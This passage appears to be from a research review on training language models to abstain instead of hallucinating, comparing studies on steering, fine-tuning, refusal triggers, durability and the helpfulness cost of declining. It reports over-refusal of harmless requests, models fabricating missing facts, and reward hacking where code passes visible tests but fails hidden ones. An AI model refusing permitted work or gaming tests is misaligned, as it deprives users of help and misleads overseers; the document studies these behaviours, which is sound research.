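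Like semantic entropy, the vote can count a repeated error as knowledge. On TriviaQA, Qwen's answers were right only 47% of the time when 20 to 25 of the 32 agreed. Rewarding such answers made the model answer too readily, and it scored 3.4 points below the model trained with the answer key. Requiring 27 answers to agree solved the problem, but finding that number takes labelled questions, and a sample of 100 gave estimates from 15 to 31. A developer who has reference answers, or a much stronger judge, can do better. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5, used as a judge without reference answers, scored 2.0 points above the vote, and the models trained with it could still name all the capitals they had known.

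These results come from short answers and models of 7 and 8 billion parameters. In three smaller models, the judges' rejections also carried over to new questions, but more weakly. Both lost categories are kinds of PopQA question. The researchers also began to study open-ended requests, but the judges' rejections did not concentrate on any category of them, so the researchers trained no models for these requests and can't say whether the effect extends to longer text.

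### Abstention that hardly carried over

Other training has generalized much less well. Zhou, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *When Silence Is Golden*, trained small Qwen2.5 models on TimeQA, a set of questions about facts that change over time. Each question comes with a long passage, and some questions have no answer for the period specified. One such question is who was married to the actress Anna Karina from 1966 to 1967. GPT-4o named a husband, although the researchers say the couple had divorced in 1965.

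The researchers fine-tuned models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters on the questions and answers, with "No Answer" as the reply to the unanswerable ones. They also trained the smaller model on examples of step-by-step reasoning and then with reinforcement learning. They tested whether abstention carried over to three sets of questions unrelated to time. HellaSwag involves choosing the most plausible continuation of a text, MMLU is the multiple-choice exam, and SQuAD contains questions about passages that may not include the answer. The table covers models trained on the easier half of TimeQA. Its first three columns give the share of unanswerable questions that each model declined, and the last gives the number of answerable SQuAD questions it declined.

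| Model | HellaSwag | MMLU | SQuAD | Answerable SQuAD questions declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, untrained | 15% | 8% | 83% | 1,047 |
| 1.5B, fine-tuned | 18% | 12% | 69% | 665 |
| 1.5B, reinforcement learning | 2% | 3% | 1% | 4 |
| 7B, untrained | 3% | 7% | 13% | 19 |
| 7B, fine-tuned | 14% | 17% | 69% | 330 |

Zhou and colleagues conclude that abstention is hard to generalise to other domains, and most but not all of the results in the table fit that conclusion. The fine-tuned 7B model correctly declined 869 more SQuAD questions than before and needlessly declined 311 more, so it had learned something useful there. On HellaSwag, it correctly declined 26 more questions but needlessly declined 90 more, so it seems to have become little more than readier to decline. Reinforcement learning nearly eliminated abstention on all three sets. The untrained 1.5B model had already declined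 so many answerable questions that its 83% on SQuAD is little evidence of good judgement.

### What the model can read off the question

Two experiments by Yue and Vance may help explain why 12 verdicts changed a model's behaviour on hundreds of capitals, while training on thousands of questions about time did little for other unanswerable questions. In the first, they rejected 80% of the right answers to eight kinds of PopQA question, which a model can recognise from the wording. The effect on new questions was about 80% as large as on the training questions. In the second, they spread the rejections over a random half of the questions of every kind, so a model couldn't tell from the wording which questions they had chosen. Almost none of that effect carried over to new questions.

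Models also failed to generalise from wrong answers that a grader happened to reward. In one experiment, the grader accepted an arbitrary 35% of wrong answers. After training, it accepted about 84% of the models' wrong answers to training questions, because the models had memorised which ones earned a reward. On new questions it accepted about 35%, as expected by chance. Training therefore seems to generalise when the rejected questions share a feature that the model can recognise from the question, such as "capital of a state that is not a familiar country", while the effect of verdicts on single answers stays limited to the questions they came from.

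This may also explain the results of Zhou and colleagues, though neither study tested this. A question about someone's spouse in 1966 is worded the same whether or not the person was married that year, so the model has to compare the question with the passage to know whether to decline. SQuAD requires a similar comparison, which could be why the 7B model did better there than on HellaSwag and MMLU.

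A general readiness to answer or decline, by contrast, can carry over to any kind of question. The reinforcement learning favoured answering, because a fully correct answer received twice the reward of a correct abstention and only about 12% of the easier questions were unanswerable. When the researchers raised the unanswerable share to 50%, the model abstained on every question.

If this is right, training should work well for categories defined by topic or form. For a category such as "questions the model would get wrong", training can only use whatever signal of uncertainty the model already has. The former-state models responded to the topic instead, and declined nearly every question in the category, including those they could answer.

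### Matched examples at the edge

Each approach sets the boundary of the category differently. In steering, the boundary depends on the gate, because the refusal directions all have much the same effect. With category refusal tokens, it depends on how the model sorts the questions. In fine-tuning, it depends on the training examples, and the most detailed work on choosing those examples concerns safety refusals.

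Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, observe that a harmful request is mostly made of harmless parts. "Can you help me create a fake testimonial video?" includes a polite opening and a request for help making a video. A model trained to refuse such requests can learn to associate refusal with those harmless parts as well, which the researchers call refusal triggers. They had GPT-4o rewrite each harmful training request to remove only the harm. For example, a request about breaking into a filing cabinet to steal documents became one about legally retrieving documents from it.

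Others had removed most refusals from a Llama 3 model. After fine-tuning on harmful requests alone, this model declined all of these harmless rewrites. It still declined 96% of them after GPT-4o reworded them so loosely that much of the original content was gone. The researchers then paired the rewrites with helpful answers as contrast examples, and compared 248 of these with about 22,000 ordinary requests from Alpaca, a general instruction dataset. The table gives percentages.

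| | Before training | With 22,000 ordinary requests | With 248 matched requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday requests refused | 5.0 | 57.2 | 21.1 |
| Arithmetic problems refused | 0.0 | 95.8 | 1.0 |
| Harmless requests that look harmful, refused | 16.8 | 99.9 | 59.2 |
| Harmful requests not refused | 85.7 | 1.4 | 8.0 |

The matched requests reduced over-refusal far more than ordinary requests did, with about a ninetieth of the data. However, they did not bring it back to its original level, and the model answered a few more harmful requests. Close matching was important, because with looser rewrites as contrast examples, the model refused 55% to 60% of everyday requests, about as many as with ordinary requests. The researchers detected refusals by looking for typical phrases, so they may have misjudged replies that declined in other words.

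The wording of refusals in the training data also affects how far refusal spreads to harmless questions. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, split each refusal in a safety dataset into a stock statement, such as "Sorry, but I can't help with that", and the reason that follows it. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on different versions of the same 256 refusals, mixed with 1,024 ordinary examples. The model trained on both parts answered only 39% of a set of harmless questions that resemble harmful ones, and refused, for example, to explain how to blow up a balloon. The share answered rose to 71% when the model was trained on the reasons alone, and to 80% when those reasons named the requested action. Compliance with harmful requests also rose, from 2% to about 5%.

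Kim and Kim think a stock statement encourages the model to rely on superficial cues. "I don't know" is also a stock statement, so by analogy, a developer might confine the behaviour to a narrower category of questions by training on replies that identify what is missing, such as "I have no record of a paper with that title". However, neither study measured hallucination. Matched examples are also easier to use for safety, because a harmful request and its harmless rewrite ask for different things, whereas a question the model can answer and one it can't may differ only in a name.

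### Keeping the model's other behaviour in place

Contrast examples protect only questions like the ones a developer thinks to include. Two studies of behaviours other than hallucination suggest more general ways to confine what a model learns.

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, fine-tuned models under one system prompt and tested them under others. They taught one model, Llama 3.1 8B, to mention goblins whenever the system prompt was "You are a helpful assistant". It mentioned them in 60% of its replies under that prompt and in 51% under other prompts. They explain this by proposing that a model has a default persona, the character it adopts without special instructions, which influences its behaviour under every prompt. Training under a prompt close to this default changes the persona, so the trained behaviour spreads widely. Across 120 fine-tuned models,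 training prompts farther from the default tended to produce narrower changes.

Their remedy adds a penalty to the training loss:

*L* = *L*<sub>task</sub> + *D*<sub>KL</sub>(*f*<sub>0</sub> ‖ *f*)

Here *L*<sub>task</sub> is the ordinary loss under the training prompt, and *f*<sub>0</sub> and *f* are the probabilities that the original and trained models give to possible replies without an added system prompt. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, *D*<sub>KL</sub>, is zero if the two are identical and grows as they differ more. With the penalty, the model mentioned goblins in 64% of its replies under the training prompt and 6% under the others. Mixing the original model's own replies into the training data worked about as well. Both methods also reduced reward hacking under other prompts, here meaning code that passes the visible tests but fails hidden ones, from 87% to about 25%.

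A penalty of this kind has to cover the behaviour the developer wants to protect. Yue and Vance also penalised their models for moving away from the originals, but only on the training questions, and the models still stopped answering questions about former-state capitals. In reinforcement learning, the penalty can also block the new behaviour. When Zhao and colleagues used it, reward hacking almost disappeared even under the training prompt. The same effect could be a problem for a developer who wants the model to learn to abstain.

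It is also unclear whether the method would work for kinds of question, because the model has to recognise the category from each question, whereas a system prompt stays the same across questions. Zhao and colleagues leave open whether their results extend to contexts that the user's wording only implies.

### Changing only the late layers

Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, asked whether a developer can limit spread through the settings of the training run. They fine-tuned five models of 7 to 14 billion parameters on bad advice in one field, such as medicine, and measured how often the models gave unsafe advice in that field and in others, such as do-it-yourself repairs. The two rates followed a simple relationship:

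Φ<sup>−1</sup>(*p*<sub>out</sub>) ≈ α + β Φ<sup>−1</sup>(*p*<sub>in</sub>)

*p*<sub>in</sub> is the rate of unsafe advice in the training field and *p*<sub>out</sub> the rate in another field. Φ<sup>−1</sup> converts a rate into a position on the standard bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 98% becomes about 2. α and β are the intercept and slope of the line. Changing the learning rate, the length of training or the weight decay (a standard penalty on large weights) mostly moved a model along the same line. A gentler setting therefore reduced the spread to the other field mainly because the model learned less of the behaviour.

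LoRA made little difference to the slope either. This weakens the argument that LoRA protects a model's behaviour outside the chosen category. At the same level of learning, it may allow about as much spillover as full fine-tuning.

The choice of which layers to train did change the slope. When the researchers trained only the first three layers on medical advice, the slope for do-it-yourself advice was 0.63, compared with 0.37 when they trained only the last three. If α is −1 in both cases and the model gives unsafe medical advice 98% of the time, the formula predicts unsafe do-it-yourself advice about 60% of the time after training the first three layers and 40% after training the last three. The slope was lower for the last three layers than for the first three in all ten pairs of fields.

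Sycophancy, however, spread to other fields at nearly the rate the model had learned it, whichever layers the researchers trained. Nobody has shown which pattern abstention follows. The late layers are a reasonable place to try, since Nguyen and colleagues saw models turn towards abstaining there, but their finding doesn't show that training those layers would keep abstention within one category.

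### An experiment on known and unknown questions

None of these studies took a category that a model can recognise from a question's wording and trained the model to decline only the questions in it whose answers it doesn't know. A developer would need to do this to reduce hallucination on one topic. Questions about who wrote a scientific paper would be a suitable test. Researchers would sort them by whether the model knows the answer, train it to decline the unknown ones and answer the rest, and then test it on papers not used in training. They would also need to test it on questions less and less like these, such as what the same papers are about, who wrote certain novels, and when certain battles took place. For each group, they would record the results for known and unknown questions separately.

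| Unknown questions declined in the category | Known questions declined in the category | Unknown questions declined elsewhere | What the model has learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most | Few | As before | To abstain selectively on one topic |
| Most | Most | As before | To avoid the topic |
| Most | Few | Many more | To be more cautious about everything |
| Few | Few | As before | Only the training examples |

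A comparison group would receive the same number of "I don't know" targets, spread at random over known and unknown questions about papers. If the results were the same, the model would be responding to the topic rather than to what it knows. The researchers could then repeat the training with matched contrast examples, with a penalty that preserves other behaviour, and with updates to the late layers only. They would compare these versions at equal rates of abstention on unknown questions in the category. Until someone runs such a test on larger models and longer answers, the best evidence for control by category will come from cases like the former-state capitals, in which the model declined questions whose answers it knew.

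## Whether the control survives new wording, long conversations and later training

A developer who has trained a model to say "I don't know" about unfamiliar drug doses will probably test it soon after training, on short questions asked one at a time. Users will phrase the same questions differently, ask them in the middle of long conversations, and keep asking them after the developer has updated the model. A model that did well across this kind of question in the first test can still lose the behaviour later, or start to abstain where it used to answer, even though the kind of question hasn't changed.

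### An extra option

A small change of format can affect whether a model abstains. In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave models logic problems that state some premises and ask whether a conclusion is true or false. Every problem had a definite answer. They then added "Unknown" as a third option, and added it to multiple-choice exams as well. The study first appeared in July 2025, but the figures here come from a later revision with newer models. They compare results on FLD, a set of artificial logic problems, and MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects.

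| Model | Logic: right without and with the option | Logic: chose "Unknown" | MMLU: right without and with the option | MMLU: chose "Unknown" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 78.4% / 53.0% | 42.4% | 89.2% / 88.8% | 1.4% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 61.9% / 23.2% | 69.4% | 76.1% / 75.5% | 2.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 76.5% / 54.1% | 38.6% | 90.1% / 90.1% | 1.8% |

When the researchers replaced "Unknown" with "Triangular" or "Cerulean", the models chose the substitute nearly as often, and in one reply a model explained that "Cerulean" would serve as a placeholder for uncertainty. Labelling the three options A, B and C also made little difference. DeepSeek chose "Unknown" on only 3.6% of the questions in a logic exam with four options, so the contrast is not simply between logic and knowledge. Perhaps models read any extra option in a true-or-false problem about premises as "neither follows"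 because that is such a natural third answer.

Ling and colleagues conclude that the models abstain on problems they can solve. To check, they removed the option again and repeated the problems on which the models had abstained. The models got about 66% right, but guessing would have given 50%. If a model knows the answer to a share α of these problems and guesses on the rest, then

0.66 = α + (1 − α)/2

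so α is about 0.32. On this estimate, which the researchers also give, roughly a third of the abstentions withheld an answer that the model had. GPT-5.4-nano lost the most accuracy on FLD, yet it got only 52.5% right on the repeat, so it was mostly declining problems it could not solve. The models also chose "Unknown" for 85% of a separate set of problems where that was the correct answer, compared with 35% of the solvable ones. The option therefore brings out real caution along with a good deal of needless abstention.

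Instruction tuning raised both accuracy and needless abstention in the two smallest sizes of Google's Gemma 4, compared with the pretrained versions. At 26 and 31 billion parameters, accuracy still rose, but the difference in abstention largely disappeared. The result also matters for methods that offer abstention in the prompt, as I-CALM does. If a developer measures abstention with "I don't know" among the listed choices and users later ask without that option, the measured rate may be far higher than the rate in actual use.

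### The same request in other words

Rewording can also change whether a model declines. In *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?*, Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan (2025) wrote five paraphrases of each of 2,000 seed prompts, producing about 10,000 harmless prompts, many of which look risky. The study is about safety refusals, so it applies to abstention only by analogy.

Mistral 7B and Qwen 3 8B each refused about 4.7% of the prompts. For every refused prompt, the researchers found the five most similar prompts that the model had accepted, and scored how differently the model processed each of them from the refused one. The score combines differences in the model's representation of the words, the probabilities it gives them, and how predictable the whole prompt is to the model. A refusal counts as confused if its average score is at least 0.75. By this measure, 40.9% of Mistral's refusals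 were confused, compared with 0.4% of Qwen's.

That hundredfold gap exaggerates the difference between the models. Their average scores were 0.737 and 0.670, and the cutoff lies just above 0.737. The score also doesn't count how often a paraphrase turned a refusal into an answer, which is what a user would notice. But Anonto and colleagues are right that an overall refusal rate can't reveal such changes. In the invented example from the opening section, a model declined 30 of 40 unknown questions. If it still declines 30 after someone rewords them all, as many as 20 decisions may have changed, ten in each direction.

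The closest evidence so far on abstention comes from Simhi and colleagues. The models they tested answered questions correctly six times in a row, then got them wrong under a new prompt. A gate on the activations could be equally sensitive to wording, because a paraphrase that changes a question's activations slightly can move them across the threshold.

### Follow-up questions and longer answers

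Most tests of abstention use single short questions with no follow-up. *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tests models in conversations with three answers each. Each conversation starts with one of 950 questions about legal cases, research, medical guidelines or programming. After each of the first two answers, a second language model, playing the user, reads the conversation and asks a follow-up question. Outside programming, the prompt on every turn includes an instruction to cite sources within the text.

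An automatic judge then takes individual claims from the answers, searches for the cited source and, where possible, reads it in full. It marks a claim as hallucinated if the source doesn't exist or doesn't fully support the claim. For programming questions, it marks the whole answer as hallucinated if any package, function or argument in it is invented. The table gives the percentage marked as hallucinated over all three turns for some models from late 2025.

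| Model | Average | Programming | Legal | Medical | Research |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, no reasoning | 58.8 | 36.8 | 46.4 | 72.7 | 79.4 |
| GPT-5.2, reasoning | 53.8 | 32.2 | 33.5 | 74.0 | 75.3 |
| GPT-5.2, reasoning and web search | 38.2 | 15.8 | 35.6 | 48.8 | 52.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.0 | 25.7 | 44.8 | 85.6 | 84.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, web search | 30.2 | 29.0 | 33.0 | 29.2 | 29.6 |
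| DeepSeek-V3.2, no reasoning | 75.8 | 67.8 | 56.4 | 89.0 | 90.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, reasoning | 76.8 | 74.6 | 55.7 | 88.1 | 88.6 |

These rates are high partly because the standard is strict. A true statement with the wrong citation counts as a hallucination, and so does a claim that its source supports only in part. On research questions, GPT-5.2 with reasoning gave a faulty reference for 28% of its claims, and 74% of its claims failed the check on content. With web search, faulty references fell to 6% of claims, but 52% still failed the content check.

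Hallucination rose from turn to turn in the legal, research and medical conversations. Fan and colleagues think the models build on their own earlier mistakes. They counted how many of the wrong references in the first answer reappeared later and found 4% to 20% across seven models, so repetition explains only some of the increase. The follow-up questions also differed from the opening ones. In programming, the follow-ups narrowed the task to fixing one function or handling one special case, and hallucination fell over the conversation. Because the questions changed as the conversations got longer, the experiment can't separate the two effects.

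Fan and colleagues wrote 350 short questions to test abstention. Those about art and research asked for details such as a painting's dimensions or a paper's authors, with the same wording for real and invented items. The real items were obscure, such as a painting by a little-known artist or a paper with fewer than 50 citations. The models abstained more on the invented items and hallucinated more on the real ones. The researchers suggest that an obscure item leaves enough of a trace in the training data to encourage a guess, while an invented one leaves none. This fits the case of Claude 3.5 Haiku and Andrej Karpathy, where a partly familiar name suppressed the model's tendency to decline. It also means that HypoTermInstruct, which uses invented terms, trains models on the easier case.

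The models abstained much more often on these short questions than in the long answers. Length may be part of the reason, but the researchers chose short questions that were obscure or impossible to answer, while the questions that called for long answers could be answered from published sources. To measure the effect of length, someone would have to request the same obscure fact by itself and as part of a longer report.

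These results describe commercial and open chat models as their developers released them. They reflect the combined effects of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and can't show how well abstention lasts in a model trained to abstain on one category.

### Training that comes afterwards

Developers usually train a model in several rounds, and a later round can undo the effects of an earlier one. Kirichenko and colleagues measured this on AbstentionBench, which contains more than 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets and covers the six scenarios from the opening section. Their main measure is recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstains.

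The researchers compared two reasoning models with the models that other developers had fine-tuned to make them. One was a version of Llama 3.3 70B trained to reason like DeepSeek's R1, and the other was s1.1, made from Qwen2.5 32B. The reasoning models abstained 24% less on average, and they abstained less even in mathematics and science, the subjects that reasoning training emphasises. The researchers had made unanswerable problems in these subjects by deleting the background from ordinary ones and leaving only the final question. The reasoning models often made up the missing facts and then solved the problem.

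A second comparison comes closer to testing durability because it follows one model through successive stages of training. Tülu 3, an open series built on Llama 3.1, has a published version from each stage. Supervised fine-tuning and then training on preferred replies mostly improved abstention, although supervised fine-tuning sharply reduced it on questions with missing context. The last stage, reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, made abstention worse. This agrees with the "hallucination tax" that Song and colleagues measured on mathematics. Abstention learned from examples can evidently weaken when later training rewards only right answers.

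When Kirichenko and colleagues raised s1.1's reasoning limit from 512 to 4,096 tokens, the model solved more problems but abstained no more often, and on one set of problems it abstained less often. It often expressed doubt in its reasoning but gave a definite answer anyway. Reasoning models did abstain more when a system prompt described when to do so, so reasoning training had not removed the ability altogether.

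HalluHard partly contradicts this. On Fan and colleagues' short questions, GPT-5.2 abstained considerably more with reasoning than without, especially on obscure real items, while the DeepSeek models showed the opposite trend. In the legal conversations, even a low setting for reasoning effort reduced GPT-5.2's hallucination rate from 46.4% to 28.8%. Higher settings gave 33.5% and 25.7%, and Claude Opus 4.5 stayed between 44.7% and 46.2% at every setting. The results disagree partly because Kirichenko and colleagues mainly compared models before and after reasoning training, whereas Fan and colleagues mostly switched reasoning on or off in a finished model. But GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek differed within one experiment, so a developer can't count on reasoning to affect abstention the same way in every model.

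### Changing the examples behind the behaviour

If later training weakens abstention, a developer might look for the examples responsible and remove them. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, tested this idea. (They are a different team from the one that scored whether a passage contains the answer.) They estimated the influence of each fine-tuning example *z* on abstention:

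*I*(*z*) = −∇*f*(θ)<sup>T</sup> *H*<sup>−1</sup> ∇*L*(*z*, θ)

θ is the model's weights, and *f* is the average per-token log-probability that the model gives to abstaining replies on 300 unanswerable questions. ∇*L* is the gradient of the loss on the example, and *H* describes how the training loss curves around the current weights. A positive score means the model is predicted to abstain more if the example is given slightly more weight in training.

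From 64,000 fine-tuning examples, the researchers took the 1,600 with the highest scores and the 1,600 with the lowest. One high-scoring example asks for the social security number of Alice from Wonderland, and the reply explains that she is fictional. They then retrained each model from the same starting point, with the examples in the same order, after changing one of the two groups in one of three ways:

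- They deleted the examples.
- They doubled their weight.
- They kept the questions but replaced the replies, either with statements of ignorance or with statements of willingness such as "Absolutely, I am fully ready to comply with your request."

Deleting or reweighting the examples had weak, inconsistent effects, sometimes in the wrong direction. Replacing the replies worked in both directions, and far better than replacing the same number of replies at random. The table shows the results when the new replies expressed ignorance. Each cell gives recall, then precision, which is the share of the model's abstentions that were on unanswerable questions.

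| Model | Original data | Random replies replaced | High-scoring replies replaced | Low-scoring replies replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B | 35% / 66% | 39% / 66% | 43% / 63% | 49% / 62% |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 48% / 75% | 48% / 67% | 56% / 69% | 63% / 64% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 42% / 73% | 47% / 72% | 63% / 66% | 49% / 72% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 47% / 77% | 50% / 73% | 60% / 71% | 63% / 68% |

The gains were largest for questions with unknown answers or false premises, the scenarios used to compute the scores. Luo and colleagues describe the side effect as minor over-refusal, but that seems too generous. For OLMo 2 7B, their figures imply that replacing the low-scoring replies roughly doubled the share of answerable questions the model declined, from about 11% to 24%. The share of all questions on which it chose correctly between answering and abstaining stayed at 70%, so the model abstained more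 readily without getting better at deciding when to. When they applied the same method to safety refusals, using the high-scoring examples cut the score on an over-refusal test from 0.52 to 0.25.

Replacing the high-scoring replies often produced a large early rise in abstention that faded as training continued, while the effect of replacing the low-scoring ones tended to grow. A developer who tests the model at only one point in training could misjudge either effect. Replies that only promised to comply reduced abstention when they made up 2.5% of the data, so a later update could weaken abstention without containing any false statement. The four models have at most 7 billion parameters, and each result comes from a single round of fine-tuning. The researchers did not first teach a model to abstain and then train it on something else.

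### What a fair test would contain

None of these five studies tested activation steering or an adjustable threshold. Later training can affect both, even though neither changes the weights. A steering vector and its gate are derived from the activations of one version of a model, and further training can shift those activations. A threshold depends on a score whose meaning can also change, as the meaning of Llama's confidence signals did during the accuracy training in TAPS. In a conversation, the activations that control a gate would also reflect earlier turns, so a film trivia question after ten medical questions might open a gate meant for medicine.

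A fair test would start with one model and one category of question, such as who wrote a given scientific paper, and set all four approaches to the same answer rate. Researchers would then change one condition at a time and keep the questions fixed. To test the effect of wording, they would ask each question in several paraphrases, with and without "I don't know" as a listed option. To test the effect of earlier conversation, they would ask the identical question at the start, after unrelated turns, and after a turn in which the model had given a false answer about the same paper. To test the effect of response length, they would request the fact by itself and as part of a full literature review.

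Testing the control after later training needs more care, because that training can change which questions the model can answer correctly. The model may start answering a question because the update taught it the answer, which would be an improvement. Researchers would therefore have to sort the questions again using a copy of the model that received the same update but no training to abstain. They would compare an ordinary update and a round of reinforcement learning on mathematics, each with and without a few examples of abstention mixed in. They would test steering and thresholds first with the old vector, gate and cutoff, and then with refitted ones, to measure how much maintenance each approach needs.

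In every condition, researchers should report how many individual decisions changed, counting known and unknown questions separately. They would also have to ask some questions twice under identical conditions, because some decisions will change by chance when a model samples its replies.

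## How much helpfulness is lost when hallucination is suppressed

A model that keeps abstaining under new wording and after later training can still be a poor assistant, because any "I don't know" may replace a right answer. Developers can reduce wrong answers by making a model decline more often or by making it choose better which questions to decline. People often confuse the two because wrong answers fall either way, but the number of right answers lost is very different.

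In an invented example, a model sorts 100 questions into three groups by its confidence. It would correctly answer 95% of the 40 questions it is most confident about, 70% of the next 30, and 30% of the last 30. The developer decides which groups the model answers.

| Groups the model answers | Right | Wrong | Declined | Share of answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 68 | 32 | 0 | 68% |
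| The 95% and 70% groups | 59 | 11 | 30 | 84% |
| The 95% group only | 38 | 2 | 60 | 95% |

Declining to answer the 30% group removes 21 wrong answers and loses 9 right ones. Declining the 70% group as well removes only 9 more wrong answers and loses another 21 right ones. Plotting right answers against wrong ones gives a curve that climbs steeply at first, to 38 right answers for 2 wrong ones, and is much flatter by the end. Only making the model more cautious moves it back down this curve.

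A better confidence score and more knowledge would each raise the curve. If the score could separate the 9 right answers in the 30% group from the 21 wrong ones, the model could give all 68 right answers with only 11 wrong ones. If the model instead learned enough to get 90% of the middle group right, answering the top two groups would give 65 right answers and 5 wrong ones. But as long as right and wrong answers overlap in confidence, a threshold that blocks the wrong answers in the overlap also blocks the right ones.

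### What current models give up

Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, publishes figures that show where deployed models stand. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, from October 2026, asks about business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. Its net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Its hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions that the model did not get right, including those it declined or answered only in part. If *S* is the net score and *h* the hallucination rate, both as fractions, the share of right answers is

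*r* = (*S* + *h*) / (1 + *h*)

Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest net score, 54, and a hallucination rate of 11%, so it gets about 59 questions in 100 right and 5 wrong. The table shows the same calculation for other models. The figures for GPT-5.5 and the two Gemini 3 models are from results that Artificial Analysis published in the first half of 2026 on the original version of the test. The company has since removed questions that had become too easy, so scores on the two versions aren't directly comparable.

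| Model | Version of the test | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | Original | 56 | 40 | 4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Original | 55 | 22 | 23 |
| GPT-5.5 | Original | 57 | 37 | 6 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | v1.1 | 68 | 22 | 10 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | v1.1 | 59 | 5 | 37 |

(Because of rounding, a row may not add up to 100.)

Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro gave about 18 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions than Gemini 3 Pro, and one fewer right answer. If Gemini 3 Pro had instead declined 19 more questions per 100 at random, it would have lost about 11 right answers and avoided 8 wrong ones. The newer version may also know more, so better choices about which questions to decline may not explain the whole improvement, but the result shows that hallucination can drop substantially with almost no loss of right answers.

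Claude Fable 5.1 gives 9 more right answers than Gemini 4 Carbon but also 17 more wrong ones, so Carbon is the better choice if a wrong answer does more than about half as much harm as a right answer does good. Google's Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate, 4%, but its net score is not among the top three, which means that it gets at most about 48 questions in 100 right and two or three wrong. That is at least 10 fewer right answers than Carbon and two or three fewer wrong ones, which is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does at least roughly four times as much harm as a right answer does good.

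A model can therefore have a low hallucination rate without being very useful. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis listed MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, with the lowest rate on the original test, at 1%. A model of that size can store few of the facts in the test, so it presumably declined almost every question it could not answer, and probably many that it could have.

Artificial Analysis's overall Intelligence Index can even fail to penalize over-refusal. It gives accuracy a weight of 10% and the absence of hallucination (100% minus the hallucination rate) a weight of 5%. Suppose that, out of every 100 questions, Fable declined one that it now gets right. Its accuracy would fall from 68% to 67%, lowering the index by 0.10 points, but its hallucination rate would also fall, from 22 in 32 to 22 in 33, raising the index by about 0.10 points. The net score doesn't have this flaw, because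 losing a right answer always lowers it by a point.

Scores on the original test rose quickly. When the benchmark appeared in November 2025, only four of 40 models got more questions right than wrong, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*, and the best net score was 13. By September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had reached 44. These scores are averages, and results vary by subject. Artificial Analysis recommends choosing a model based on its intended use rather than its general performance.

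*SimpleQA Verified* separates knowledge from caution less clearly. Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) corrected labels and removed duplicates from OpenAI's SimpleQA to produce its 1,000 short questions. About three fifths of them ask for a date, a person or a number, according to Epoch AI's *SimpleQA Verified*. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best F1 score at the time, 55.6, which is the harmonic mean of its accuracy over all questions and its accuracy over the ones it attempted. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that the model answered 54.5% of all questions correctly, and together the two scores imply that it attempted about 95% of them. By December 2025, Gemini 3 Pro had raised accuracy over all questions to 72.1%, a gain in knowledge that would allow fewer hallucinations at any level of caution.

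Two older comparisons show the extremes of this loss. On SimpleQA, gpt-5-thinking-mini gave fewer than half as many wrong answers as o4-mini and almost as many right ones. On one set of factual questions in HalluLens, a benchmark by Bang and colleagues, a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B hallucinated least of all the models when it answered, but it declined 56.77% of the questions that had answers. Some of those refusals may have been justified, because the model may not have known the answers. Still, a developer who compared only hallucination rates would have chosen this model without seeing how often it declined.

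### What a refusal costs the user

Counting lost answers doesn't show how much users mind losing them. Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, showed 599 people in the United States 18 questions, one at a time, each with an AI's reply. The questions came from TruthfulQA, a set about common misconceptions, such as whether spicy food causes ulcers. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had written a correct answer and a hallucinated one to each question in advance. One group of participants saw nine correct answers and nine hallucinated ones. Two groups saw two refusals among the 18 replies, and two saw four. In one group of each pair, the refusals also gave a reason, either a lack of relevant information or conflicting information.

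Participants rated their satisfaction with each reply from 1 to 5. These are the averages for the four groups that saw refusals.

| Refusals among 18 replies | Right answers | Hallucinations | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two, no reason | 3.75 | 2.98 | 1.23 |
| Two, with a reason | 3.77 | 2.99 | 1.91 |
| Four, no reason | 3.75 | 3.03 | 1.24 |
| Four, with a reason | 3.78 | 3.09 | 1.41 |

People preferred a hallucination to a refusal in every group, although they rated hallucinations less accurate than right answers, about 3.1 out of 5 against 3.9. Giving a reason for refusing helped when refusals were rare, but when they were twice as common, the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. If a developer rewarded a model with ratings like these, even an answer certain to be wrong would score higher than a refusal, so the model would learn never to abstain. Nahar and colleagues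 give this warning about training on human feedback in general.

Participants' opinion of the whole system varied much less, and after all 18 replies the five groups gave it similar ratings for qualities such as competence and trustworthiness. But people with a strong need for definite answers rated the system that never refused 0.41 points higher than the others. They were also somewhat worse at telling right answers from hallucinations, so relaxing the threshold to please them would expose them to more mistakes that they are less likely to notice.

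Nahar and colleagues also found that refusals did not make people trust the remaining answers more. The design gave people no reason to, because the researchers rotated the refusals over the questions, so half of the remaining answers were right in every group (9 of 18, 8 of 16 or 7 of 14). If a model refused mainly the questions it would get wrong, a higher share of its remaining answers would be right, and users might come to notice.

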